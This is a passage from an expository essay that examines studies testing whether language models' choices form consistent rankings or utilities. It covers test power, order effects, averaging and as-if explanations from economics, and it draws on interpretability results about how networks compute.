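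Wasson and colleagues set a harder test in 2026. They used sets of seven situations, each violating a different moral principle, such as physical care, fairness, loyalty or sanctity. They presented six of these sets, ranging from severe to mild violations, in two orders to five models, which gave 60 choice sets. Of these, 36 satisfied the weak utility model, 8 satisfied the high certainty model and 13 satisfied the random utility model.

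| Model | Weak utility (of 12) | High certainty (of 12) | Random utility (of 12) | Same result in both orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or which triples formed cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. Wasson and colleagues conclude that the transitive structure is partial and unstable, and that only GPT-5.2 came close to what an assessment of moral competence would require.

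The count of 26 treats small and large changes alike. GPT-5.2's two rankings of the most severe situations differ only in the order of two adjacent items, the drunk man's sexual offer and the courthouse graffiti. Grok's ranking of the fourth set almost reversed, and running over a squirrel went from the worst act to the second mildest. Comparing Grok's two rankings pair by pair shows that in 18 of the 21 pairs it favoured the same number, "1" or "2", whichever situation had that number, so we can learn very little from those answers about how it judged the situations.

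### How demanding the tests are

A pass is informative only if a chooser without a ranking would probably have failed. The chance that such a chooser fails is the test's power, which for transitivity depends mainly on the number of options. Coin flips usually pass with three options, but they produce a ranking of five options only 12% of the time and of seven only 0.24% of the time. If the models in Wasson and colleagues' study had chosen by coin flip, on average 0.14 of the 60 choice sets would have satisfied the weak utility model. In fact 36 did, which is strong evidence of order within the sets, although the paper presents the figure as disappointing.

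Coin flips are not the only alternative to a ranking, though. Suppose a tester lists the seven situations in a fixed sequence and always puts the earlier one first. A model that answered "1" every time would then produce a perfect ranking, in the tester's own sequence. Reversing every pair exposes such a model, because its ranking reverses as well. For this reason a ranking that survives the reversal, as GPT-5.2's did in two sets out of six, is much better evidence than one that appears in a single order. (In a third set, GPT-5.2 produced the same cycle in both orders.)

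A test can also be too strict to be informative. The random utility model allows almost no deviation when choices are nearly certain. If the probabilities are 0.9999 for $x$ over $y$, 0.9999 for $y$ over $z$ and 0.999 for $x$ over $z$, the left side of the triangle inequality is 1.0008, above the limit of 1. Yet this chooser follows the ranking $xyz$ at least 999 times in 1,000. In the third set of situations, Llama 4 ranked all seven with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair and still failed the random utility test. So the 47 failures on that test include some choice sets with a very clear ranking.

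### What averaging does to the results

Researchers often average a model's answers over several wordings or examples before they look for a ranking. Wasson and colleagues tried this by averaging a model's 12 choice probabilities for each pair of moral principles, across the six severity levels and two orders. Four of the five language models now satisfied both the weak and the random utility model, and all four ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as mildest, as most people do. Gemini passed the random utility test on its averages, though it had failed on all 12 separate sets.

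A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers two versions of the same three comparisons as follows.

| | $P_{xy}$ | $P_{yz}$ | $P_{xz}$ | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | cycle |
| Version 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | cycle |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | $xyz$ |

Each version fails both the weak and the random utility test, but their average passes both. A set of probabilities passes the random utility test if it is a mixture of rankings, and an average of such mixtures is also a mixture of rankings. So if every version passes that test, their average must pass too. On the weak utility test, the average can fail even when every version passes.

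Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artifact and write that for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok it does not match the ranking from any individual set. That is true of DeepSeek and Grok, but the paper's own listing shows GPT-5.2 producing exactly its averaged ranking in the fourth set, in both orders. For GPT-5.2, averaging makes a ranking the model did produce seem to hold across more sets than it does.

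Averaging the two orders of a pair, as Mazeika and colleagues and Song and colleagues do, is a reasonable way to remove the effect of position, because both orders contain the same situations. The six severity levels contain different situations, so an average over them describes how the model treats kinds of wrongdoing on the whole. That average may predict the model's average answers to new examples, but it doesn't show that any single answer came from the averaged ranking.

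### Ladders and prices

A test on a fixed list of options can only show whether the answers fit each other. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ask whether the pattern extends to altered versions of the options. They took outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues and varied one property in each, as one might vary a generator's quality from poor to excellent. This gave ladders of seven versions, from least to most desirable, and 100 ladders passed their checks. They compared every version with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each, in both orders. If a model ranks the versions as intended, a better version should win against a given statement at least as often as a worse one.

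Each model produced 3,000 curves of seven win rates. The share of curves that never fell ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and averaged 59.5%. Six models were tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Detectable trend, reasoning off | Detectable trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
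| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning added 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family, and the mid-sized Mini did better than the full model whether reasoning was on or off. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the coherence of language models and that coherence does not simply grow with capability. They suggest that distillation, which trains a smaller model to copy a larger one's behaviour, may even increase coherence.

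A flat curve counts as a pass. If a model always chooses preventing a war over a minor benefit, all seven versions of the benefit have a win rate of zero. That is sensible, but it doesn't show how the model ranks the seven. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of the curves never fell but only 58.0% had a statistically detectable trend, so at least 22% passed without one. The share with a trend was lower in all six models when reasoning was on, so some of the gains may come from flatter curves.

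At the other extreme, tiny dips in win rates count as failures. GLM-4.5 Base, which has not been fine-tuned, has the lowest score, 10.1%, even though a curve that never falls accounts for about 96% of the variation in its win rates, one of the best fits. Ajayi and colleagues scored this model from its token probabilities, which can show very small dips that 20 yes-or-no trials would miss.

Not every dip violates transitivity. If version 4 beats an outside statement 95% of the time and version 5 beats it 90% of the time, both still rank above the statement, so there is no cycle. Such a dip can occur even with fixed utilities. In the Thurstonian model, suppose version 4 has a mean of 1 and the statement a mean of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. Version 4 then wins 84% of the time. If version 5 has a higher mean of 1.1 but a variance of 1.5, it wins only 78% of the time. A dip creates a cycle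 when version 4 beats the statement more than half the time, version 5 beats it less than half the time, and version 5 beats version 4 in a direct comparison.

Ford and colleagues tested an even stricter kind of consistency, in which the sizes of the numbers have to match as well as their order. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

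Suppose a model gives 300 dollars as the most the person would pay for a flight that costs 220, and 400 dollars for a flight that costs 360. The person gains 80 dollars from the first flight and 40 from the second, so the second would have to be 40 dollars cheaper to be equally good. If the model answers 70 when asked directly how much cheaper it would have to be, no single value for each flight fits all its answers.

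No model passed. Five models gave answers that no single set of values could explain in each of the nine combinations of domain and personal description, and Qwen 3.6 did so in four. With the best-fitting values, the typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model. The test assumes that an offer's worth is the item's value minus its price, which would be wrong for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues conclude that one utility function can't faithfully summarize such judgments, and recommend checking them against human ones.

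### What a failed test excludes

Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. To conclude that it did not choose by consulting a ranking, a tester must assume that such a ranking would stay the same between questions, that the model would understand each option the same way each time, and that nothing else would affect its answers. A failed test therefore rules out only a fixed ranking, applied without interference to the options as the tester described them.

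Wasson and colleagues go further. They treat a ranking as necessary for weighing moral values, and write that without one "no attribution of moral weighing is warranted". But the academic in the money pump weighs prestige against pay in every choice and still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These preferences may be irrational, but they come from weighing two values. A cycle is evidence against a single scale that ranks every option, and a model could weigh values without such a scale.

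Even the narrower conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations, and the studies differ in how far they do so.

| Study | Random variation | Order of options | Form of answer | Understanding of the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seror | Comparison with random picks | Menus drawn at random | Option number only | Not checked |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Repeated answers, fitted variances | Both orders, pooled | One letter | Rewordings, on two models |
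| Song and colleagues | 20 answers per pair | Both orders, pooled | One token | Six number formats |
| Wasson and colleagues | Exact probabilities | Both orders, kept apart | One token | Not checked |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 20 answers per pair | Both orders, pooled | With and without reasoning | Direct comparison of versions |
| Ford and colleagues | 15 answers per question | Not varied | Dollar amount | One wording per question type |

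A model with a fixed ranking will sometimes produce a cycle by chance if its answers vary. Ford and colleagues deal with this most thoroughly by testing whether the average answers disagree by more than sampling variation would explain. Random variation can also hide a failure. Qwen had the largest average error on hotels but the fewest statistically clear failures, probably because its answers varied more from call to call.

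Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so their results have no sampling noise, but they still count probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 as opposite choices. Their list of cycles suggests that many failures were narrow. Of the 24 choice sets that failed the weak utility test, 15 have only one cyclic triple among their 35 triples. In each of those 15, changing one of the 21 answers would restore a complete ranking. This pattern fits poorly with a model that has no ranking at all. It could come from a ranking with an occasional error, or from a process that treats a few pairs differently.

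A preference for the first option can produce a cycle of answers even when the model has a fixed ranking. Suppose a model scores the unfair grade at 3, the graffiti at 2 and the ambassador's joke at 1, and adds 1.5 to whichever situation comes first. If the graffiti comes before the grade, the graffiti wins by 3.5 to 3. If the joke comes before the graffiti, the joke wins by 2.5 to 2. If the grade comes before the joke, the grade wins by 4.5 to 1. These answers form a cycle. Averaging the two orders recovers the ranking in this case, so a cycle that remains after averaging is stronger evidence against a ranking than one that appears in a single order. Wasson and colleagues kept the orders separate, so readers can see the effect of position, but that effect could explain some of the failures they found.

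**First tokens and written answers.** Wasson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a model's most probable first token does not always match its full written answer, and they accept this as a limitation. It would be most serious if the models tended to begin with something else, such as an explanation or a refusal. In their data, however, "1" and "2" together received at least 98% of the probability on average in every model, so the models were at least starting their answers in the required form.

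The results of Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models would often answer differently if they wrote some reasoning first. A pass or failure without reasoning therefore can't be assumed to hold for the same model with reasoning.

**A different understanding of the options.** The tester may classify a situation one way and the model another. Human raters assigned the moral principles that Wasson and colleagues use, and they also judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations in all six sets. A model that puts physical care first may be responding to severity instead. This weakens any claim about which principles a model ranks highest, but it does not explain a cycle. A different understanding could explain a cycle only if the model understood the same sentence differently depending on what it was compared with. The ambassador's joke, for example, might seem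 disloyal next to the graffiti but merely rude next to a teenager laughing at an amputee.

The ladder study has a partial check for this. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to directly compare two versions from the same ladder, the models agreed with the intended order 91% to 99% of the time. GPT-5.4 without reasoning agreed 99% of the time, although only 41% of its curves never fell. Its failures are therefore unlikely to come from disagreeing with the intended order. They could still occur because some versions are so similar that the model detects the difference only when it sees them side by side. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for neighbouring versions.

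A language model might use different rankings in different circumstances. The random utility model describes a language model that draws a ranking at random for each question, independently of which pair it is shown. Wasson and colleagues found that 47 of their 60 choice sets don't fit this description exactly, though some come very close.

The test does not cover a ranking that depends on the question itself. A model could have one ranking for questions about prices and another for questions about trade-offs, or one that shifts with the order of the options. The results of Ford and colleagues suggest this, since in every model they tested, disagreements were more common between their two kinds of question than within one of them. But five of the six models also contradicted themselves in more than a third of the comparisons that used only the trade-off question, so a separate ranking for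 each question type would not explain all the answers. A tester who allows a new ranking for every prompt can explain any set of answers, as the earlier argument about utility functions showed, so the proposal is useful only if the tester states in advance which circumstances change the ranking.

### Competence and performance

Competence and performance have two meanings in this debate. For Wasson and colleagues, moral performance means producing appropriate answers, and moral competence means producing them because of the morally relevant features of the case. In this sense, a model can perform well without being competent, for example by repeating familiar verdicts. Linguists and psychologists use the same words to describe the reverse, having an ability but failing to show it. A person who knows how to add may still get a long sum wrong because of tiredness or a memory lapse. In that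 sense, a model could have a ranking and still fail the test because something interferes when it answers.

Ajayi and colleagues interpret the effect of reasoning in this second way, suggesting that it gives a model access to an evaluative structure it already has. Reasoning helped least in the subject areas where coherence was lowest, such as religion and personal freedom. They argue that it should have helped most there if it built coherence from nothing. GPT-5.4, for instance, went from 7% to 10% on religion but from 56% to 90% on life and species.

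These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the religion category contains only one ladder and the life and species category only four. The GPT-5.4 models also show the opposite pattern, since Nano had the lowest score without reasoning and gained the most from it. Reasoning lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score by almost nine points, so it can make answers less consistent as well as more consistent. A model could show the same gains whether it worked out a ranking from scratch while reasoning or retrieved one it already had.

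Hidden competence is a reasonable hypothesis when there is evidence of the ability apart from the failed test. Without such evidence, a researcher could credit any model with a perfect ranking and blame every cycle on interference. GPT-5.4's 99% agreement on direct comparisons shows that it can order the versions of an outcome when it sees two of them together. It doesn't show that the model assigns each version a value it could use in a comparison with an unrelated statement.

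## How different processes can produce the same consistent choices

Researchers rarely spell out the argument that takes them from a passed test to a claim about the inside of the model. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The model's choices pass a consistency test.
2. Therefore some utility function fits the choices.
3. The best explanation of the fit is that the model computes something like that function.
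4. Therefore the model decides by weighing the options against each other.

The second line follows from mathematical results such as Afriat's theorem. The third line is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on what else could explain the fit. Mazeika and colleagues ask whether language models are "merely parroting opinions" or have coherent value systems that shape their decisions, and they treat coherent choices as evidence of value systems. By parroting they mean repeating isolated opinions, and a set of unrelated opinions would be unlikely to fit a utility function. But several other processes also produce choices that fit one.

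### A rule that never compares bundles

Suppose a model always spends half its budget on rice and half on beans. With a budget of 6, it buys 3 units of rice and 1.5 of beans when rice costs 1 per unit and beans cost 2. When the prices are swapped, it buys 1.5 units of rice and 3 of beans. Each bundle would have cost 7.5 at the other prices, so the model could not afford either bundle when it chose the other, and its choices satisfy GARP.

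The rule passes at all other prices too, because it exactly maximizes the utility function $u = xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are the quantities of rice and beans. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two prices. Within one menu the prices are fixed, so the bundle with the largest $xy$ is also the one with the largest

$$(px)(qy)$$

This is the amount spent on rice times the amount spent on beans. Two amounts with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the best bundle splits the budget in half. At the first prices, (3, 1.5) has a utility of 4.5, while (4, 1) and (2, 2) also cost 6 but have a utility of 4.

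The model follows the rule by halving one number and doing two divisions. It works out only one bundle and never assigns it a value. Yet a model that calculated $xy$ for every affordable bundle and chose the one with the highest result would buy the same food, so no number of ordinary budget menus could distinguish the two.

The two models would behave differently if the menu changed form. Suppose the shop has only 2 units of rice left, at prices (1, 2). A model that maximizes $xy$ buys both units and spends the remaining 4 on beans, which gives (2, 2). A model that follows the rule literally sets aside 3 for each food, buys (2, 1.5) and has 1 left over. If a tester instead offers a choice between two ready-made baskets, the rule doesn't determine a choice.

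Some economists and philosophers would say that a model that always splits its budget prefers balanced baskets, because they define a preference as a stable pattern of choice. Even on that view, the model would not be computing utilities and comparing them.

### Random choosers with orderly averages

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that some patterns in market data can arise even when shoppers follow no rule. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), an essay on Becker's paper, uses onions as an example. When onions become more expensive, a fixed grocery budget buys fewer of them, so even shoppers who fill their baskets at random will buy fewer onions on average.

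Peck (2006) writes this as a formula. Each shopper spends a random share $\alpha$ of the budget $I$ on a good with price $p$. If the average share is $\bar\alpha$, the average purchase is

$$\bar{x} = \bar\alpha\, I / p$$

Average demand for a good falls as its price rises, whatever the distribution of the shares. If all shares are equally likely, the average share $\bar\alpha$ is one half. With 6 to spend, the average basket is then (3, 1.5) at prices (1, 2) and (1.5, 3) at prices (2, 1). A large crowd of random shoppers therefore has the same average demand as a shopper who follows the half-and-half rule or one who maximizes $xy$.

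Becker concluded that the main evidence for saying households behave "as if" they were rational "can equally well justify" saying they behave as if they were irrational (quoted in Fresh Economic Thinking's *Gary Becker knew rationality was not required*). He meant this as a defence of standard economics, since the usual predictions about markets would hold even if people were not rational. *Of Microfoundations* draws the opposite lesson, arguing that if demand would look the same however people decided, it is no evidence of how they decide, and that its regularity comes from the budget constraint. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, also judge the defence "weak".

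Random choice does not plausibly explain the best results from language models, because those tests examine individual answers. A single random shopper will violate GARP if offered enough menus, and coin flips produce far more cycles than the largest models do. Moscati and Tubaro discuss six experiments on human demand that used Becker's random chooser as the alternative to rational choice, and Seror similarly compares language models with random picks.

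Becker's point still matters when a tester averages many answers before looking for order, because the average may have order that no single set of answers has. It also matters when the format of the question imposes some of the order. If the instructions allow only "A" or "B" as a reply, a model that follows them will express a choice between every pair of outcomes, but this completeness comes from the instructions.

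### A table of stored answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers write out in advance every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and outputs the next line. It would talk as sensibly as the programmers could, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own. On this view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

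A table of choices could be far smaller than Block's impossibly large table of conversations. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs. At one bit per pair, the answers would fit into 16 kilobytes, and a model with billions of parameters has room for that. If the person filling in the table followed a ranking, the answers would contain no cycles. But the machine would look up each answer in a single cell without using the ranking, so changing that cell would leave all the other answers as they were.

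The best argument for inferring a decision process from consistent choices is that the fitted utilities also predict answers left out of the fit, and predict them more accurately for more capable models. If the model's answers were unrelated entries in a table, utilities fitted to some of them would predict the others no better than chance.

Unrelated choices are very unlikely to form even an approximate ranking by chance. A table of choices between every pair of 500 outcomes can be filled in $2^{124{,}750}$ ways, but only 500! of these, about $2^{3{,}767}$, match a strict ranking. Even if we also count every table that differs from some ranking in up to a tenth of its cells, the total is below $2^{62{,}300}$, so less than one table in $2^{62{,}000}$ would qualify.

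A table of answers copied from a ranking would pass this check. But if a language model used such a table, we would need to explain how training filled it in. Hardly any text compares receiving a kayak with an asteroid devastating the Earth, so training can't have set every answer from an example of its pair. The model has to generalize from some pairs to others, and it could do this by storing a score for each outcome, which takes 500 numbers instead of 124,750 separate answers.

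A model that scores each option could also compare a new, 501st outcome with all the others straight away, whereas a stored table would have no entries for it. If the answers are reliable, a tester could find the new outcome's place in the ranking with nine comparisons and predict the remaining 491. Accurate predictions for unseen pairs therefore make a stored table implausible and suggest that the model has some score for each option, but they don't show what the score measures.

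### Scores that measure something else

A simple program could score options by the emotional tone of their words. Suppose its word list gives "lovely" 3 points, "gift" 2, "picnic" 1, "cure" 2, "ruins" −2, "disease" −2, "deadly" −3, and every other word 0. The program adds up the points in each option and picks the one with the higher total.

| Option | Total |
|---|---|
| A neighbour brings you a lovely gift | 5 |
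| Rain ruins a picnic | −1 |
| A cure ends a deadly disease | −3 |

These choices are perfectly transitive, and a tester who had fitted the totals could predict every unseen pair. But the program ranks a spoiled picnic above the end of a deadly disease, because it responds to the words and has no representation of the events they describe.

The third line of the argument is literally true of this program, which computes a number for each option and uses it to choose. The fourth line is false if "weighing the options" means comparing how good the outcomes would be. "Something like that function" could therefore mean either any internal score that orders the options or a score that reflects the model's assessment of how good each outcome would be. The counting argument supports only the first meaning.

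A capable language model would not make the picnic mistake, but it could use a subtler version of the same shortcut. Pleasant wording and good outcomes usually go together on a list that runs from kayaks to asteroid strikes. The checks in seven languages don't rule this out, because translation tends to preserve a sentence's tone.

Some other results from Mazeika and colleagues count against crude tone scoring. For instance, a simple sum of word scores would not generally make a lottery worth the average of its prizes. The researchers also wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations can lead to the same two endings with different probabilities. One start might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. In more capable models, the utilities of the starting situations were closer to what their likely endings would justify. The fit stayed poor when the researchers substituted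 unrealistic probabilities.

They read this as evidence that models value some situations as means to an end. The evidence is reasonable, but the tone of the descriptions would produce the same pattern if situations that usually end well are also described more pleasantly. With unrealistic probabilities, the tone would no longer match the endings, so tone would also explain the poor fit in that case.

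Imitation is harder to rule out. Developers first train a language model to continue text that people wrote. An author with settled views gives consistent answers, so a model that predicts those answers well will also give consistent answers.

Mazeika and colleagues showed that their method works on imitated preferences. As a baseline for the models' political leanings, they instructed Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to simulate more than 30 political figures and party averages, and obtained utilities for 150 policies, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, from each simulation. One network thus yielded more than 30 sets of utilities, though Llama probably doesn't hold the values of every politician it simulated. Even when the prompt assigns no role, the utilities might describe a character, the helpful assistant that developers trained the model to play.

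They also found that the utilities of more capable models resemble each other more, even across model families, and they suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. Models may be acquiring similar values from similar texts, but imitation would explain the result equally well, because better imitators of the same texts should also give more similar answers.

Imitation doesn't produce consistency automatically, though. A model that always gave the majority answer of several authors could produce a cycle even if each author had a perfectly consistent ranking, as in the earlier example of mixed rankings. To be consistent, the model has to imitate a single author or a group of authors who largely agree. And to predict how a politician would judge an unfamiliar policy, it may have to work out the politician's concerns and weigh them against each other. In that case the model does weigh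 options, but it uses the politician's values. Imitation therefore casts more doubt on whether the values are the model's own than on whether it weighs options. If the model is imitating, its utilities should also change when the prompt assigns a different role, as they did for the politicians.

### Networks that learn the same task differently

Researchers have looked for such differences in trained networks. The most thoroughly studied example is modular addition, which works like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 59. They concluded that the networks learned at least two different algorithms. Both first place each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

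In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

In the Pizza algorithm, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. For example, the midpoints of 10 and 3, 0 and 1, and 5 and 8 are all on the line through 15°.

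Unlike the Clock algorithm, this algorithm cannot tell apart the sums of pairs that sit opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

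A tester can sometimes use logits to distinguish two algorithms that produce the same correct sums. In the Pizza algorithm, the logit for the right answer should be lower when the two numbers being added are nearly opposite each other on the circle that represents them, while in the Clock algorithm the distance between them should make no difference. Zhong and colleagues found the dependence that Pizza predicts in a network with constant attention weights, but not in one with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in the first network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula for 75%.

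McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these are two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both carry out the same, more abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the sum down to a set of candidates, and several groups together identify the answer. McCracken and colleagues compare the two networks to programs that search a graph in the same way, one using a linked list and the other a queue.

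In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind, and found the same disc of midpoints in both. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Because the disc is a flattened version of the torus, the researchers count even these networks as using the same overall map from inputs to answers.

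This disagreement is partly about what the Clock networks compute and partly about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. Two networks can follow the same procedure at one level of description and differ at a more detailed one. The same problem arises for the claim that a language model compares options by a stored value. Many arrangements of attention heads and neurons could do that, so a researcher who makes the claim has to say which internal differences would make it false.

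He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, found lower-level differences among ten copies of Pythia-160m, a small language model, whose training differed only in the random seed. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, and all ten networks were 91% to 99% accurate. He and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer. They replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt that had a different answer, and checked whether the model switched to that answer more than 90% of the time. Two networks needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining network, the smallest set they found had five.

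This is better evidence about where the networks carry out the computation than about how they do it, because three heads in one network might share a procedure that a single head carries out in another. But He and colleagues also constructed two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and the other a simple chain, that provably have the same output probabilities for every input at a fixed delay. No number of trials that record only those outputs can favour one network over the other, whereas recording from a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials.

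### Several mechanisms in one model

A single model can also use different mechanisms for closely related questions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuit behind each variant of a task, such as versions with active and passive sentences. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another. A model's answers to related questions can therefore agree without all coming from the same steps.

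*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When instructed to answer yes or no, the model answered "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaced "yellow". The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. Instead, some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others responded when they did not.

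The researchers tested this on the prompt about yellow by weakening a feature for "yellow" and strengthening one for "red" in the input to these heads. (A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers have linked to a concept.) The model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Again, the researchers found no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first. It seemed to use the difference between 18 and 23 to identify 5 as the correct second number.

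A model can therefore say that bananas are yellow and judge the sentence "bananas are yellow" to be true without using the judgment to check the first answer. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that the mechanisms behind these two responses "aren't connected to each other". Kamath and colleagues do not claim this, and the two mechanisms could share some features for bananas and colours. In the same article, Josh Batson of Anthropic compares a model to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another, where it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks.

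The comparison is about contradictions, but the banana case is a bigger problem for interpreting agreement. If a model's stated probabilities match its decisions, as in the belief-action tests, one internal estimate might drive both, or training might have produced two mechanisms that usually agree because both fit the same facts. The difference would matter to a developer who corrected the model's statements and expected its decisions to follow.

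*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports coherent answers that may have had no stable source. In a version of the game twenty questions, the researchers told a language model to secretly choose one of ten numbers or ten objects, and a second model tried to identify the target with yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked the first model there which target it had chosen. The main game continued without this question.

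In the games with GPT-4o, the checks found no contradictions between its answers, but the target it named changed in 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects, and at least once in every game. For example, if the list includes 12, 28 and 44, and the model has answered that its number is even and below 50, it can name 28 after one turn and 44 after the next without contradicting either answer.

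Other models did contradict themselves, and reasoning sometimes improved their answers while making the target less stable. In games with numbers, DeepSeek-V3.1 contradicted itself in 81% of games without reasoning and 29% with it, but its target changed in 38% of turns without reasoning and 54% with it.

Luo and colleagues inferred the secret choice from what the model said in the separate branch and did not look for it in the activations. A model might hold a steady choice and misreport it. But it could also give the same answers in the game without holding any choice, by checking each new question against its earlier answers in the conversation.

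In the large preference tests, the model answers each question in a fresh conversation, so it can't be matching its answers to its earlier choices. If the answers still agree, the agreement has to come from the wording of the questions or from the model's weights, since the conversations have nothing else in common.

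## Whether a stable pattern of choice is all that a preference is

Suppose a language model's choices are perfectly consistent, but nobody knows whether it scores the outcomes, imitates an author or does something else. Some economists and philosophers would still say that it has preferences, because a stable pattern of choice is all that a preference is. On that view, a claim about the model's outputs can fully describe its preferences. Others hold that a preference is a state that causes the pattern, so two systems could make the same choices even if only one had the preference.

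### The billiard player and the addict

The best-known defence of as-if theories is the one the economist Milton Friedman gave in 1953. He argued that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion before each shot. Players don't do this, but the predictions are still good because someone who couldn't roughly match the calculated shots would not be an expert. Similarly, economists can assume that firms calculate the most profitable price, even if managers set prices by habit, since firms with unprofitable habits tend to close. Friedman concluded that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

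Friedman also accepted that such a theory has limits. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather, so the theory has to include the conditions under which the formula works. A theory can also succeed for one purpose and fail for another. An economist who assumes that firms will use any means to gain monopoly power may correctly predict which industries will adopt a common pricing system, but a prosecutor won't necessarily find letters or memos that prove a conspiracy. Someone who wants to know whether a language model is deceiving its users is closer to the prosecutor's position, because the answer depends on what the model believes as well as on what it outputs.

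Friedman's reason for trusting the predictions applies only partly to language models. Competition removes firms that stray too far from maximizing profit. Developers train models to predict text and to give answers that people like, and this training doesn't directly penalize a model for ranking a kayak inconsistently against 499 other outcomes. The main evidence that a fitted utility function will keep predicting a model's choices therefore has to be its record of predictions so far.

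Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended a more radical position. They accept that psychology can give economists ideas, as Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) notes. But according to Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, they hold that economists should test theories only against choices, and that a theory has no content beyond what it implies about choices. On this view, two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. For example, if ordinary budgets were the only menus anyone could face, "the shopper always spends half the budget on each good" and "the shopper maximizes $xy$" would make the same claim.

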